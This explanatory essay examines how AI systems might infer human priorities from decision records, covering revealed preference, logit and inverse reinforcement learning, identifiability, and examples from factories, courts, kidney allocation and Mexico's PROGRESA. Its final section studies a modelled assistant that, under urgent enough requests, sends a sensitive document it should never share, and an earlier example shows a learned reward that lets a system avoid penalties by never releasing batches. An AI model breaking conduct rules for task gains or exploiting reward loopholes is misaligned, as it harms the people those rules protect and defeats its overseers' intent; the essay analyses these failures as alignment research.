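# Whether an AI system can learn human trade-offs and judgment from a record of past decisions

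## Decision records and what a system might learn from them

A decision record is a log of what people decided. A full entry gives the situation, the options available at the time, the option chosen and, if known, the outcome and any later correction. Hospitals, lenders, courts and factories keep such logs, often to settle disputes or satisfy an auditor. Some researchers now want to train AI systems on them, hoping that a system could learn what the decision-makers cared about and then judge new cases as well as they did.

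Economists were inferring people's preferences from their choices before machine learning existed, a method they call revealed preference. Much AI research has adopted this method, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in their critique of the practice, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study factory schedules and delivery routes in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*. They ask whether a set of observed decisions is enough to uncover the hidden preferences, constraints or rules behind them. A harder question is whether a system that had uncovered these would judge well in a case unlike any in the record.

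### The parts of a record

The simplest decision record is a list of pairs. Holani and colleagues write each pair as (u, x), where u is the context and x is the decision the expert made in it. The context might be an order book, a staff list or a test reading, but it rarely includes everything the expert saw.

Many logs leave out the options people chose from. A satellite trace of a car journey, for example, shows the road the driver took but not the other roads the driver considered. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for learning from travel data, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain that analysts therefore have to generate the alternatives themselves, and that if they leave some out, their estimates of what drivers care about can be wrong.

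The outcome is what happened after the decision. A correction is a later human act that overrules, edits or reverses the decision. Logs tend to record both incompletely, and a missing entry is ambiguous. A decision that nobody corrected may have been right, or nobody may have checked it.

### The inspector's log

In a hypothetical example, a factory inspector decides whether to hold or release finished batches of goods. She sees the probability p that each batch is faulty. Holding a batch causes a delay that costs C = 10,000 euros, and releasing a faulty one causes a loss L. She held a batch at p = 5% and released one at p = 2%. The factory reworks every batch she holds, so nobody learns whether a held batch was faulty. A supervisor sometimes overrules her afterwards.

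Her log doesn't record L, the harm she expects from a faulty batch. A system could infer it, if at all, only from where she draws the line between holding a batch and releasing it.

### Trade-offs, constraints and consequences

A trade-off is how much of one thing a decision-maker will give up for a given amount of another. For example, an inspector might accept a delay costing 10,000 euros to eliminate a 5% chance of a fault.

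A constraint is a consideration that other considerations cannot outweigh, however strong they are. For example, a pharmacist will not hand over a controlled drug without a prescription, no matter how long the customer has waited or how much they offer to pay.

Judgment is consequence-sensitive if it changes when the expected consequences change, even if the case looks the same. For example, a dispatcher sends a lorry of gravel over an old bridge every week, but refuses to send it when it is carrying the same weight of petrol.

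Trade-offs and constraints can be hard to tell apart in a log. Holani and colleagues give the example of a production planner who knows from experience that mixing too many product families in one plant causes bottlenecks. The planner might well call avoiding such mixes a rule. In their model, each such rule carries a reward for keeping it, and the planner breaks the rule when the gain from breaking it is larger. By the definitions above, the planner is making a trade-off, but one that requires a large gain to justify breaking the rule. If a pharmacist's log shows no exceptions, the pharmacist may be following a constraint, or may be making a similar trade-off in which no customer's case has yet justified an exception.

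There is also a case that fits neither definition. Tan and colleagues argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no common scale on which to weigh them. They argue that a utility function cannot express this because it gives each option a single number. Such a person still has to choose, and the log records the choice in the same way as any other.

### Why learn from a record at all

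An employer could instead write the rules down, or ask the experts what they weigh. Both are worth doing, and both leave something out.

Much expert judgment never became a set of rules. The planner with the product families may never have put that knowledge into words, and firms often keep their written procedures secret. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a judgment written criteria leave out. They collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts: papers that conferences accepted, patents that examiners granted, stories that readers voted for. They call these judgments "found" because people had made them for real, unlike "elicited" judgments, which a researcher asks for. They then trained one model directly on the texts and verdicts and limited another to explicit criteria. A program could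 check some of these criteria, and a language model applied the others from written descriptions.

The model with direct access to the verdicts predicted better in all seven fields studied. The researchers estimated that explicit criteria could account for at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but for only 61% to 85% in a group of fields that includes peer review and creative writing. They ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, but do not claim that it is unspoken expertise. Most of the judgment could be put into words in every field, but algorithms had found the criteria by searching the texts and verdicts, so writing them required a record.

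Asking people also produces errors. For example, people tend to overstate what they would pay for a product. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a summary of 77 studies in which the median hypothetical price exceeded the price in real trials by as much as 39%.

People can also misjudge which considerations influenced their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of emails and chose the one they would rather have AI help them draft. Afterwards they ranked four considerations by importance, putting urgency first and the effort of writing the email just behind it. Effort had the strongest relation to their actual choices, and urgency had almost none. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a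 rule that weighted all four considerations equally and 61.3% for one with weights taken from behaviour. The study and these differences were small, and always predicting the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time.

A larger study found better self-knowledge. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in a famous paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.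 Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, since about half the people choosing homes had considered only one attribute and just had to name it. Excluding participants who relied on a single attribute, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues then showed other people a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participant. So asking people for their weights can be more accurate than inferring them from past choices, at least when a human does the inferring. However, the researchers treated the weights fitted to the choices as the truth, so the comparison cannot identify a person who reported her priorities correctly but failed to act on them.

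### Predicting, recovering priorities, deciding well

A system might learn any of three things from a record of past decisions. It might learn to predict the next decision. It might learn the priorities behind the decisions, meaning how much each consideration counts against the others and which ones are constraints. Or it might learn to decide well in cases the record does not cover. Prediction is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can hide part of the record from the system and count how many of the hidden decisions it predicts correctly.

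A model can predict a person's choices well without choosing well itself or representing what the person is trying to achieve. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. A person chooses 100 times between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning after round 50. Suppose the person plays the better machine from the start, takes five rounds to notice the swap, and then changes over for good. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the model played for itself, it would stay on one machine and could expect 50 payouts, the same as from tossing a coin to choose, while the person could expect 77. The model also doesn't represent payouts, which the person was playing for.

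Centaur, a large language model that its developers trained further on psychology experiments, can fail in a similar way to that toy model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) puts its training data at 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people, one of the larger records of human choice used for this purpose. Namazova and colleagues found that in the slot-machine task, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the ordinary language model it was built on. When Centaur played alone, it adapted to the swap more weakly than the ordinary model did, and in some runs it never changed machines. In a second task, Centaur predicted real people's choices well but again behaved differently when it played alone. People explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn, and Centaur did not show this pattern.

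A model can also outperform others on a task while predicting human choices poorly. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven openly available models on a card-sorting task in which the player must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The model that sorted best, a small one called Nox, predicted human choices worse than a guess that gives every option equal odds. The evidence is thin, because Nox sorted only 32.1% of cards correctly where chance gives 25%, and when Hou made every model take its most probable option, the best predictor of human choices also sorted best. On another task, Nox both performed best and best predicted human choices. Because performance and prediction don't always go together, a developer has to measure both.

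Recovering priorities is a separate problem, because different priorities can produce the same decisions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that learn a professional's methods by observation, acknowledges that many accounts of how the professional thinks will fit any finite set of observations. Similarly, Tran and colleagues point out that a model of drivers' preferences may reproduce today's routes but still poorly forecast what drivers will do when the city adds a toll or closes a road. They ask researchers to test the model's predictions on unseen journeys on the same roads, and to use a different setting to test whether the model carries over. To check the preferences themselves, researchers need a real intervention, or artificial data in which they set the preferences in advance.

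A system can sometimes do well without learning anyone's priorities. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how much one aim should count against another. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goals that would explain a series of observed actions. Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert is maximizing a weighted sum of features the programmer already knows. Their algorithm uses her demonstrations to search for behaviour that does nearly as well by that sum, and they showed that it succeeds even though it may never find her actual weights. The guarantee applies to the task she demonstrated, and performance is measured by her own standard, even if that standard is poor.

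Knowing the priorities is not enough either, because a system that knew exactly how much the inspector wants to avoid a faulty batch would still decide badly if it misjudged p.

Her log shows how a system can achieve one of the three aims without the others. One system learns a cutoff between 2% and 5%, while another compares the cost of delay with the risk of a fault. Both reproduce her two decisions. If a new production line cuts the delay cost to 1,000 euros, the cutoff system will still release batches at 2%, but the other may start holding them. We can't tell from the log which system is closer to how she thinks.

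A system learning from her decisions would need to infer how large she considers L to be, given that she holds at 5% and releases at 2%. Her judgment may not have the form of a weighted sum at all. Faults can come to light only in batches she releases, so it is unclear how much outcomes can add to the record of her decisions. If she releases a batch she should have held, she may have made a mistake, or she may care less about faults than her employer does. She may also treat the same reading differently on different days, and a colleague may use a different threshold.

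What can a system learn when the supervisor overrules her decision, or lets it stand? And what will a system trained on the log do if both of them have underrated the same danger for years? A line of explanation beside each decision might help the system with a batch unlike any before it, provided that the explanation gives the real reason. Developers are also building AI agents from workplace decisions and corrections, and how those agents perform is evidence of how much a system can learn from a record of decisions.

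## Estimating trade-offs from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without guessing at their thoughts. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, economists say she has revealed a preference for tea. With enough purchases, they can rank her preferences, provided the purchases are consistent with one another.

Past choices may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the inspector's factory has one space left on each day's lorry. On Monday she sends paint instead of glue, on Tuesday glue instead of varnish, and on Wednesday varnish instead of paint. The first two choices imply that she prefers paint to varnish, but the third implies the opposite. No fixed preference can explain all three.

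Later economists turned this idea into a test. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases contain no such cycle, there is some utility function that they maximize. Hal Varian published a practical way to check for cycles in 1982. Passing the test reveals little about which utility function the shopper has, because many usually fit the same purchases. A shopper can also fail without being confused. The glue customer may have been in a hurry on Tuesday, and the log may have left that out. Even a single slip among a thousand choices can be enough to fail the test.

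### From two decisions to a range

A ranking isn't enough to work out how much one thing matters compared with another. The options also need quantities attached, as they have in the inspector's log. Holding a batch costs C, which is 10,000 euros, and releasing it has an expected loss of pL. If she wants the lower expected cost, she holds the batch when pL exceeds C.

She held a batch at p = 5%, so 0.05 × L must be at least 10,000 euros, which makes L at least 200,000. She released one at p = 2%, so 0.02 × L can be at most 10,000 euros, which makes L at most 500,000. Her two decisions imply that she considers a faulty batch as bad as 20 to 50 delays.

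A third decision narrows this range only if the batch's probability falls between those of the first two. If she holds a batch at 3%, L must be at least about 333,000 euros, and if she releases it, L is at most that. Holding a batch at 40% would show only that L is at least 25,000 euros, which we already knew. A long log of easy cases can therefore contain less information about her trade-offs than a few hard ones.

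The calculation assumes that she believes the p in the log and that she weighs costs by adding them up. Later sections discuss why these assumptions may not hold. It also assumes that she never makes mistakes. If she once held a batch at 1%, perhaps because she misread the gauge, no value of L would fit her choices, since it would have to be at least 1,000,000 euros and at most 500,000.

### Allowing for slips

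Economists and AI researchers deal with slips by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The usual version is the logit model. For the inspector it is

P(hold) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(pL - C))).

The term pL - C is the advantage of holding over releasing, in euros. When it is zero, she is equally likely to do either. The number b, which is never negative, sets how strongly her choices respond to this advantage. At b = 0 she ignores it and holds half the time. As b grows, the model approaches the strict rule of the previous calculation, in which she always holds when the advantage is positive and always releases when it is negative.

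Suppose L is 300,000 euros and b is 0.0005 per euro. At p = 5% the advantage of holding is 5,000 euros, and the formula gives a 92% chance that she holds. At p = 2% the advantage is minus 4,000 euros, and the chance falls to 12%. The stray hold at 1% is no longer impossible, with a probability of about 3%.

To estimate L and b, an analyst tries different pairs of values. For each pair, she calculates the model's probability for every decision in the log and multiplies these probabilities together. She keeps the pair with the highest product. Two decisions are too few, because if b is large enough, any L between 200,000 and 500,000 euros makes both almost certain, and the analyst has no reason to prefer one value to another. She needs many batches, including some near the line, where the inspector's decisions vary. If the inspector holds about half of the batches at 3.3%, the line is there,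 and L is about 300,000 euros.

With more than two options, the model makes the probability of choosing each one proportional to exp(b × its value). This is a form of the Luce model, which McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys along with other models of choice between separate alternatives.

### Ratios, and considerations that move together

Choices determine the ratio of L to C, but not the absolute size of either, because when the exponent is multiplied out, b appears only in the products bL and bC. If L and C are both halved and b is doubled, every probability stays the same. From the log alone, an observer could learn that the inspector considers a fault 30 times as bad as a delay, but not how much she minds either one. A careful inspector with mild feelings and a careless one with strong feelings can leave identical logs. The estimate of L is in euros only because the factory's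 accounts supply the cost of a delay.

Past decisions can fail to determine even the ratios between weights. Suppose the inspector cares about injuries to customers and about the firm's reputation, and in every batch on record a fault would damage both to the same degree. A weight of 3 on injuries and 1 on reputation then gives every batch the same score as a weight of 1 on injuries and 3 on reputation. More batches of the same sort wouldn't distinguish the two weightings. The difference matters when a batch arrives whose fault would embarrass the firm without hurting anyone.

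Real considerations are rarely perfectly correlated, but even partial correlation makes their weights hard to estimate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent a person's values as separate scores and her priorities as the weights on them. They tried to learn both from demonstrations in two simulations. In one, modelled on Shanghai's road network, correlations among the drivers' values made the weights harder to learn.

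### Sequences of decisions

So far we have treated each batch as a separate decision. In practice, a held batch takes up space in the rework bay, and a full bay changes what the inspector can do the next day, so a decision that looks odd by itself may make sense as part of a plan.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in a 2000 paper, handles such cases. The analyst describes the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. She also chooses a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. She then looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, under which the observed behaviour earns the highest expected total.

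Many reward functions meet that requirement. One of them gives zero to everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among explanations that extends the logit idea to whole sequences of actions. Their maximum entropy method finds the most even probability distribution over possible routes that matches the expert's averages, such as how many miles she drives on motorways. If the effects of each action are certain, a route's probability is proportional to exp(its total reward), so better routes are more likely and equally good ones are equally likely.

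This narrows the possible explanations but does not identify the true one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) starts from an earlier theorem about this kind of noisy expert. Whatever number is assigned to each situation as the value of being in it, exactly one reward function would produce both those values and the expert's observed behaviour. An analyst who watches one expert in one environment therefore has one free choice for each situation.

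The reason is that the timing of rewards can change without changing which actions are best. For example, a system trained on the inspector's log might learn a penalty of 10,000 euros each time a batch enters the rework bay, while another learns the same penalty but applies it when the batch leaves. As long as every batch that enters also leaves, and delays in the penalty don't matter, the two totals are equal and the systems behave identically. But in a factory where batches can stay in the bay indefinitely, the second system can avoid every penalty by never releasing a batch.

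Observing the same priorities in a different environment can help identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition, calculated from the transition probabilities and discount factors, for when two experts with the same reward function but different environments reveal it up to a constant. They also prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward function if some part of the situation, such as the weather or customer demand, changes regardless of what anyone does. The inspector might love rainy days or hate them, and her decisions would be the same. This gap does no harm as long as nobody can influence the weather.

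An analyst who can choose the situations in which she observes an expert needs fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available environments, then has the expert act in whichever one would be most informative. In the paper's experiments, the reward function it learned transferred to other environments as well as those learned by the comparison methods, with as few as a fifth as many demonstrations. An analyst working from a log of past decisions can't request new demonstrations. The nearest substitute is a period when conditions happened to change, such as a month when the rework bay was closed.

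Sometimes a system can act well without resolving the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that fit the evidence. They observe that most existing methods pick one member of this set arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss across the set is smallest.

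The inspector's two decisions give a feasible set of L from 200,000 to 500,000 euros. For any batch above 5% or below 2%, every L in this range leads to the same decision. At 3%, releasing has an expected cost of 6,000 to 15,000 euros, against 10,000 for holding. Holding could be up to 4,000 euros worse than releasing, and releasing could be up to 5,000 euros worse than holding, so a system that has to choose should hold. By the same reasoning, it should release at 2.5%. A developer can use the size of the possible mistake to decide whether to look for more evidence.

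All of these methods assume that the expert's choices serve her goals, apart from random errors. Dropping that assumption creates a deeper ambiguity, discussed in the section on telling mistakes apart from values.

### Learning the costs behind a schedule

A weekly production schedule may have millions of possible alternatives, too many for an analyst to list and compare. In inverse optimization, the analyst instead writes down the problem she thinks the planner was solving, minimizing total cost within the limits of the plant, and leaves some of the costs blank. A computer then searches for values of those missing costs that would make the recorded schedules the best available, or close to it.

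Holani and colleagues measure closeness by how much the recorded schedule's total cost exceeds that of the best possible schedule, under the costs being tried. Their algorithm guesses a set of costs and, for each recorded case, looks for a feasible schedule with a lower total cost than the planner's. It adds any such schedule to a list, then revises the costs to shrink the gap between the planner's schedule and every listed alternative. It repeats this until it finds no new schedules or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Here too, the analyst has to rule out setting every cost to zero in advance, because that would make any schedule look perfect.

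Their method learns the planner's costs together with the strength of her working rules, such as using a second machine only when the first is busy. They tested it on shift assignment, production planning and real delivery routes from an Amazon research competition. Across the three cases, modelling costs and rules together improved predictions. However, the analyst supplies the candidate rules, so the method cannot find a rule that the analyst left out. It also treats the plant's physical limits and official rules as known.

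### A highway agency's priorities

Economists have also tried to infer the priorities of institutions. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, in 1965 a Berkeley graduate student brought McFadden data on where California's highway department had decided to put freeways. Economists at the time lacked tools for analysing choices among separate options, such as different freeway routes. McFadden finished his work on the problem in 1968.

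McFadden set out the method in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975) and applied it to California's route decisions in a second article with the same title (1976). He wanted to use the consequences of the agency's decisions to infer a criterion that the agency acted as if it were following. He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the choices, how much weight they implied the agency gave to indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced the routes.

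The implied weights describe the pattern of decisions, not necessarily anyone's opinion. A seven-member commission appointed by the governor made the final decision on each route, and perhaps no member held the priorities that best explain its choices. The weights can still help to predict the next route or to expose a priority that nobody would defend in public.

### Whom did Mexico's anti-poverty programme favour?

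An institution that puts one group ahead of another may care more about that group, or may expect it to benefit more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, tried to separate these explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars, if they went to regular doctor's appointments, sent their children to school, or both. A poverty score determined which households in a village were eligible.

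An analyst cannot tell from the ranking alone whom the score favoured. Suppose a programme gives two households equal priority, and the payment would improve life by three units in the first and one unit in the second. The programme is then treating each unit of improvement in the first household as worth a third as much as one in the second. If it ranks the first household slightly higher, it may still be giving that household a lower weight, but an analyst without an estimate of the gains would conclude the opposite. The same problem would arise if the inspector held more of the batches bound for hospitals, because she might care more about patients, or those batches might be more likely to be faulty.

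Björkegren and colleagues could estimate the gains because the programme had started with an experiment. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. The researchers studied 6,642 households with both a child of five or younger and a child aged 6 to 16. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how a treatment's effect differs between kinds of people, to predict each household's gain in consumption, children's health and school attendance.

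They then fitted a version of the logit model to the ranking. The model gives the probability that the top household would rank first among all households, then that the next would rank first among those remaining, and so on down the list. The value of enrolling a household is its welfare weight times the sum of its gains, with separate weights on health and schooling and a constant for the value of enrolment itself. The welfare weight depends on five characteristics, including income, household size and whether the head of the household is indigenous. If every household had gained equally, the researchers could not have separated the weights on households from the weights on outcomes.

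The score gave indigenous households 47% higher priority. But they also gained much more consumption from the programme, and after accounting for this, the researchers found that the implied welfare weight on them was 11.7% lower than on other households. If the programme had weighted all households equally, it would have given indigenous households much higher priority than it did. The researchers predicted that average consumption would then have been about 2% higher, though young children would have been ill slightly more often.

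The score also implied extra weight for poorer and larger households. Each additional person raised a household's weight by 5.7%, and each additional 1% of income lowered it by 0.14%. The estimated weights on health and schooling were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The best estimate for health was negative, which would mean the programme placed a negative value on improving children's health, but the margin of error included a small positive value.

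The lower weight on indigenous households is statistically clear, but it doesn't show that officials cared less about them. The score's designers were trying to predict which households were poor, not which would gain most, and they didn't have the experiment's results when they wrote it. The study also assumes that any outcome it leaves out has no value. If officials cared about a characteristic missing from the model, its influence could appear as a preference about something correlated with it, such as income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to audit a policy after the fact. An official who objects to the 11.7% can change the score.

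### Manski's doubts

The economist Charles Manski doubts that researchers can learn what people want for society from what they choose. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), he argues that even inferring how people trade income against leisure is difficult, and that learning their preferences about how society should distribute things is harder still.

Part of Manski's case is a short proof that a person who cares about equality as well as her own circumstances will act exactly as a selfish person would if two conditions hold. More equality must never change which of her own options is best for her, and the population must be so large that her actions have no effect on the overall distribution. For example, a worker who wants a more equal country still chooses her hours to suit herself, because working less would not make the country more equal. Her choices therefore don't show what she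 wants for others. Manski acknowledges that some behaviour doesn't fit this account, such as small donations to large charities.

He prefers stated-choice studies, in which researchers describe hypothetical situations and ask respondents to predict what they would choose, or how likely they would be to choose each option. He argues that the great advantage of these studies is that researchers can ask about situations that have never occurred. The inspector's log has no batch between 2% and 5%, for example, but someone could ask her what she would do with one at 3%, or with a fault that would harm only the firm's reputation. Hypothetical answers have their own errors, however, as the studies of overstated prices showed.

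Manski's proof applies to people living under a policy, and he says the same person might choose differently if she were setting the policy. A planner's choice changes the distribution, so it can reveal what she is willing to give up for equality. The officials who ranked Mexican households were in that position, and so is an inspector whose decisions affect other people. The proof doesn't apply to records of such decisions, but these records can reveal only the priorities implied by the choices of whoever was in charge. Manski wants to know the preferences of the whole population, and he points out that a political process need not maximize any measure of the general welfare.

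Björkegren and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence by surveying 315 Mexican residents in 2021. The weights that residents gave to different households were statistically indistinguishable from those implied by the programme's original score, except for a small difference over the age of the household head. However, the errors were large enough that the comparison could have missed sizeable disagreements. The two sources differed on health. Residents valued preventing one day of a child's illness at about a third of a person's daily consumption, while the values consistent with the score were at most 2%.

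## Whether human judgment can be written as a weighted sum

Most of the estimates in the previous section assume that people multiply each consideration by a weight, add the results and pick the option with the highest total. The logit model allows for mistakes, but its totals are still weighted sums. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also use weights, but they mention other researchers who rank values in order of importance instead.

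A weighted sum trades off every pair of considerations at a fixed rate. If the inspector considers a faulty batch as bad as 30 delays, that rate applies in both quiet and busy weeks. A weighted sum also allows enough of one consideration to outweigh any given amount of another.

### Four forms of judgment

Suppose the inspector's log also shows which batches could injure a customer if faulty. The log has four entries, all from mid-month, and each time a delay would have cost 10,000 euros. She held an ordinary batch at p = 5% and released another at p = 2%. She also held two batches that could injure someone, one at p = 2% and the other at p = 1%.

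An inspector using a weighted sum could have made these decisions. She might put the loss from a faulty batch at 300,000 euros and add 1,200,000 if the fault could injure someone. The expected losses from releasing the four batches are then 15,000, 6,000, 30,000 and 15,000 euros, so she holds every batch except the second.

An inspector with a constraint could have made the same decisions. She never releases a batch that could injure someone. For ordinary batches, she weighs possible faults, at 300,000 euros each, against the cost of delay.

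Another possibility is an ordered checklist, in which the first decisive reason settles the matter. She first checks whether a fault could injure someone, and if so, she holds the batch. If not, she holds it if p is at least 3% and releases it otherwise. She doesn't consider the cost of delay at either step.

Finally, her weights may depend on context. She might use the weighted sum above for most of the month, but triple the weight on delay in the last week, when delivery targets are due.

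All four forms fit the log perfectly, but they give different results for new batches. The first two batches below arrive mid-month.

| New batch | Weighted sum | Constraint | Ordered checklist | Context-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone, p = 1%, delay costs 50,000 euros | Release | Hold | Hold | Release |
| Ordinary, p = 5%, delay costs 50,000 euros | Release | Release | Hold | Release |
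| Ordinary, p = 5%, delay costs 10,000 euros, last week of the month | Hold | Hold | Hold | Release |

More entries like the original four wouldn't help, because the cost of delay and the time of the month never varied. Even a varied log can't fully establish a constraint. If the inspector adds 6,000,000 euros for a possible injury instead of 1,200,000, the weighted sum also favors holding the first batch in the table unless the delay costs more than 63,000 euros. Each further hold raises the lowest price for an injury that fits the log, but no finite log can rule out every price.

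### Checklists in court

When every consideration is a yes-or-no question, a weighted sum can reproduce an ordered checklist exactly. With three questions, an analyst can give the first a weight of 4, the second 2 and the third 1, so that the later answers together never outweigh an earlier one. The two methods can produce different decisions only when considerations vary in amount.

The best-known study of professionals who seem to use a checklist is Mandeep Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), which compared two models of bail decisions in two London courts. The law expects magistrates to consider many facts about the defendant and the alleged offence, but a much simpler procedure described the decisions in one court. The first check is whether the prosecution opposed unconditional bail, the second is whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody,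 and the third is whether the police had. The first yes leads to conditions or custody, and three noes lead to unconditional bail. In both courts, a checklist of this kind predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed and combined more of the facts.

Dhami's result is good evidence that the magistrates relied on a few earlier decisions by other people. It is weaker evidence that they judged by checklist, because a weighted sum could produce exactly the same decisions. Each yes would count for one point, and a total of one or more would lead to conditions or custody.

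### Models built to follow people's rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn such rules from choices between kidney patients. In earlier interviews about these choices, people had described shortcuts such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, or just counting the features in each patient's favour.

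Their model has two stages. It first transforms each feature separately, for example by flattening every number of dependents above zero to the same value. It then adds the transformed features and compares the totals:

P(choose A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) - hᵢ(Bᵢ)]).

Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature i, hᵢ is the transformation for that feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the logit model. If every hᵢ is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum. If hᵢ can change with another feature, such as whether the patient has dependents, the weights depend on context.

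Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about choice. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each alone, except where the model allows one feature to alter the effect of another. The derivation also requires a technical condition on the range of probabilities. People sometimes violate these assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may describe an idealized version of how someone decides.

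The study tested the new model on two groups of people. The 15 people in the first group had made an average of about 383 usable choices each, and the 40 in the second had made about 330. Each person had a separate model, trained on 70% of their choices and tested on the rest. The new model predicted 90% of choices correctly in both groups. An ordinary logistic model, which uses a weighted sum, predicted 90% correctly in the first group and 89% in the second.

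So the fixed exchange rate made predictions of these choices almost no worse. But the forms could differ very little in this test. In the first group, for example, patients had zero, one or two dependents, so a rule that treats one and two the same differs from a straight line only in how it spaces those three values.

The researchers also simulated five deciders whose rules they knew. One used an ordered checklist, preferring first a patient with dependents to one without, then the patient who would gain more years of life, then the one who had waited longer. On average, the new model scored 89% and the logistic model 85%. The new model did better on every decider except one that counted the features favouring each patient.

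A model can also suggest a different account of someone's reasoning without predicting their decisions much better. For one real participant, the new model was 78% accurate and the logistic model 76%. The new model's fitted curves suggested that years of life gained mattered to this person only when a patient had no dependents. The logistic model could not represent this pattern because it gives years of life the same weight in every case. It is not known whether participants would recognize their own reasoning in such curves, and Cousins and colleagues call for user studies to find out.

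### Rules that give way to high stakes

A weighted sum that predicts well in ordinary cases may fail when the stakes are unusually high. Brennan, Lo and Zhao analyse this problem in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), using a mathematical model of AI agents. In each situation, an agent chooses between a task action, which completes its job, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant asked for a document can send it or withhold it. The urgency of the request sets the task stakes, T, and the sensitivity of the document sets the conduct stakes, R.

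One kind of agent, the fixed linear policy, weighs the two with fixed weights a and c:

P(task action) = 1/(1 + exp(-(aT - cR))).

If a is positive, this probability approaches 1 as T grows, whatever the value of R. If a request is urgent enough, an assistant with this policy will almost certainly send a document that it should never share. It becomes more likely than not to send the document once T exceeds cR/a, a threshold that Brennan and colleagues call the "price". A designer can remove this threshold by setting a to zero, but the assistant then ignores urgency everywhere and sends the document at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it sent.

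A simulation of 144 situations, with both stakes running from 0.25 to 3, illustrates this. When the rule's stakes, R, are below 2, the simulated humans trade the two stakes off against each other. When R is 2 or more, they never reward the task action. The best-fitting fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With these weights, at R = 2.5, the agent breaks the rule more often than not only if the task stakes exceed about 3.4, just above the simulation's maximum of 3. A developer who checked only the simulated situations would therefore never see this happen at that value of R.

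The learned policy uses counts instead of fixed weights. It tracks how often each situation has arisen (n) and how often the environment rewarded the task action there (k). If it starts from an even chance, it takes the task action with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 20,000 rounds, each situation has arisen about 139 times. Where the humans never rewarded the task action, the policy breaks the rule with probability 1/141, or about 0.7%, however high the task stakes.

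The learned policy has this advantage because experience can set a different balance between the task and the rule in each situation. It doesn't depend on keeping the two separate, since Brennan and colleagues show that the policy can also work from a single score for each action. Learning a balance for each situation requires more data, and the policy needed about nine encounters per situation before it outperformed the best fixed weights. In a situation it has never encountered, it goes back to an even chance.

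An agent that learns by counting past cases never acquires a true constraint, because its probability of breaking a rule falls towards zero without reaching it. If it starts with an even chance of breaking the rule, it will break it about 4.5 times on average over 139 encounters with a situation where doing so is never right. A designer can build in a prohibition instead, but if the prohibition is a mistake, the agent will never discover it.

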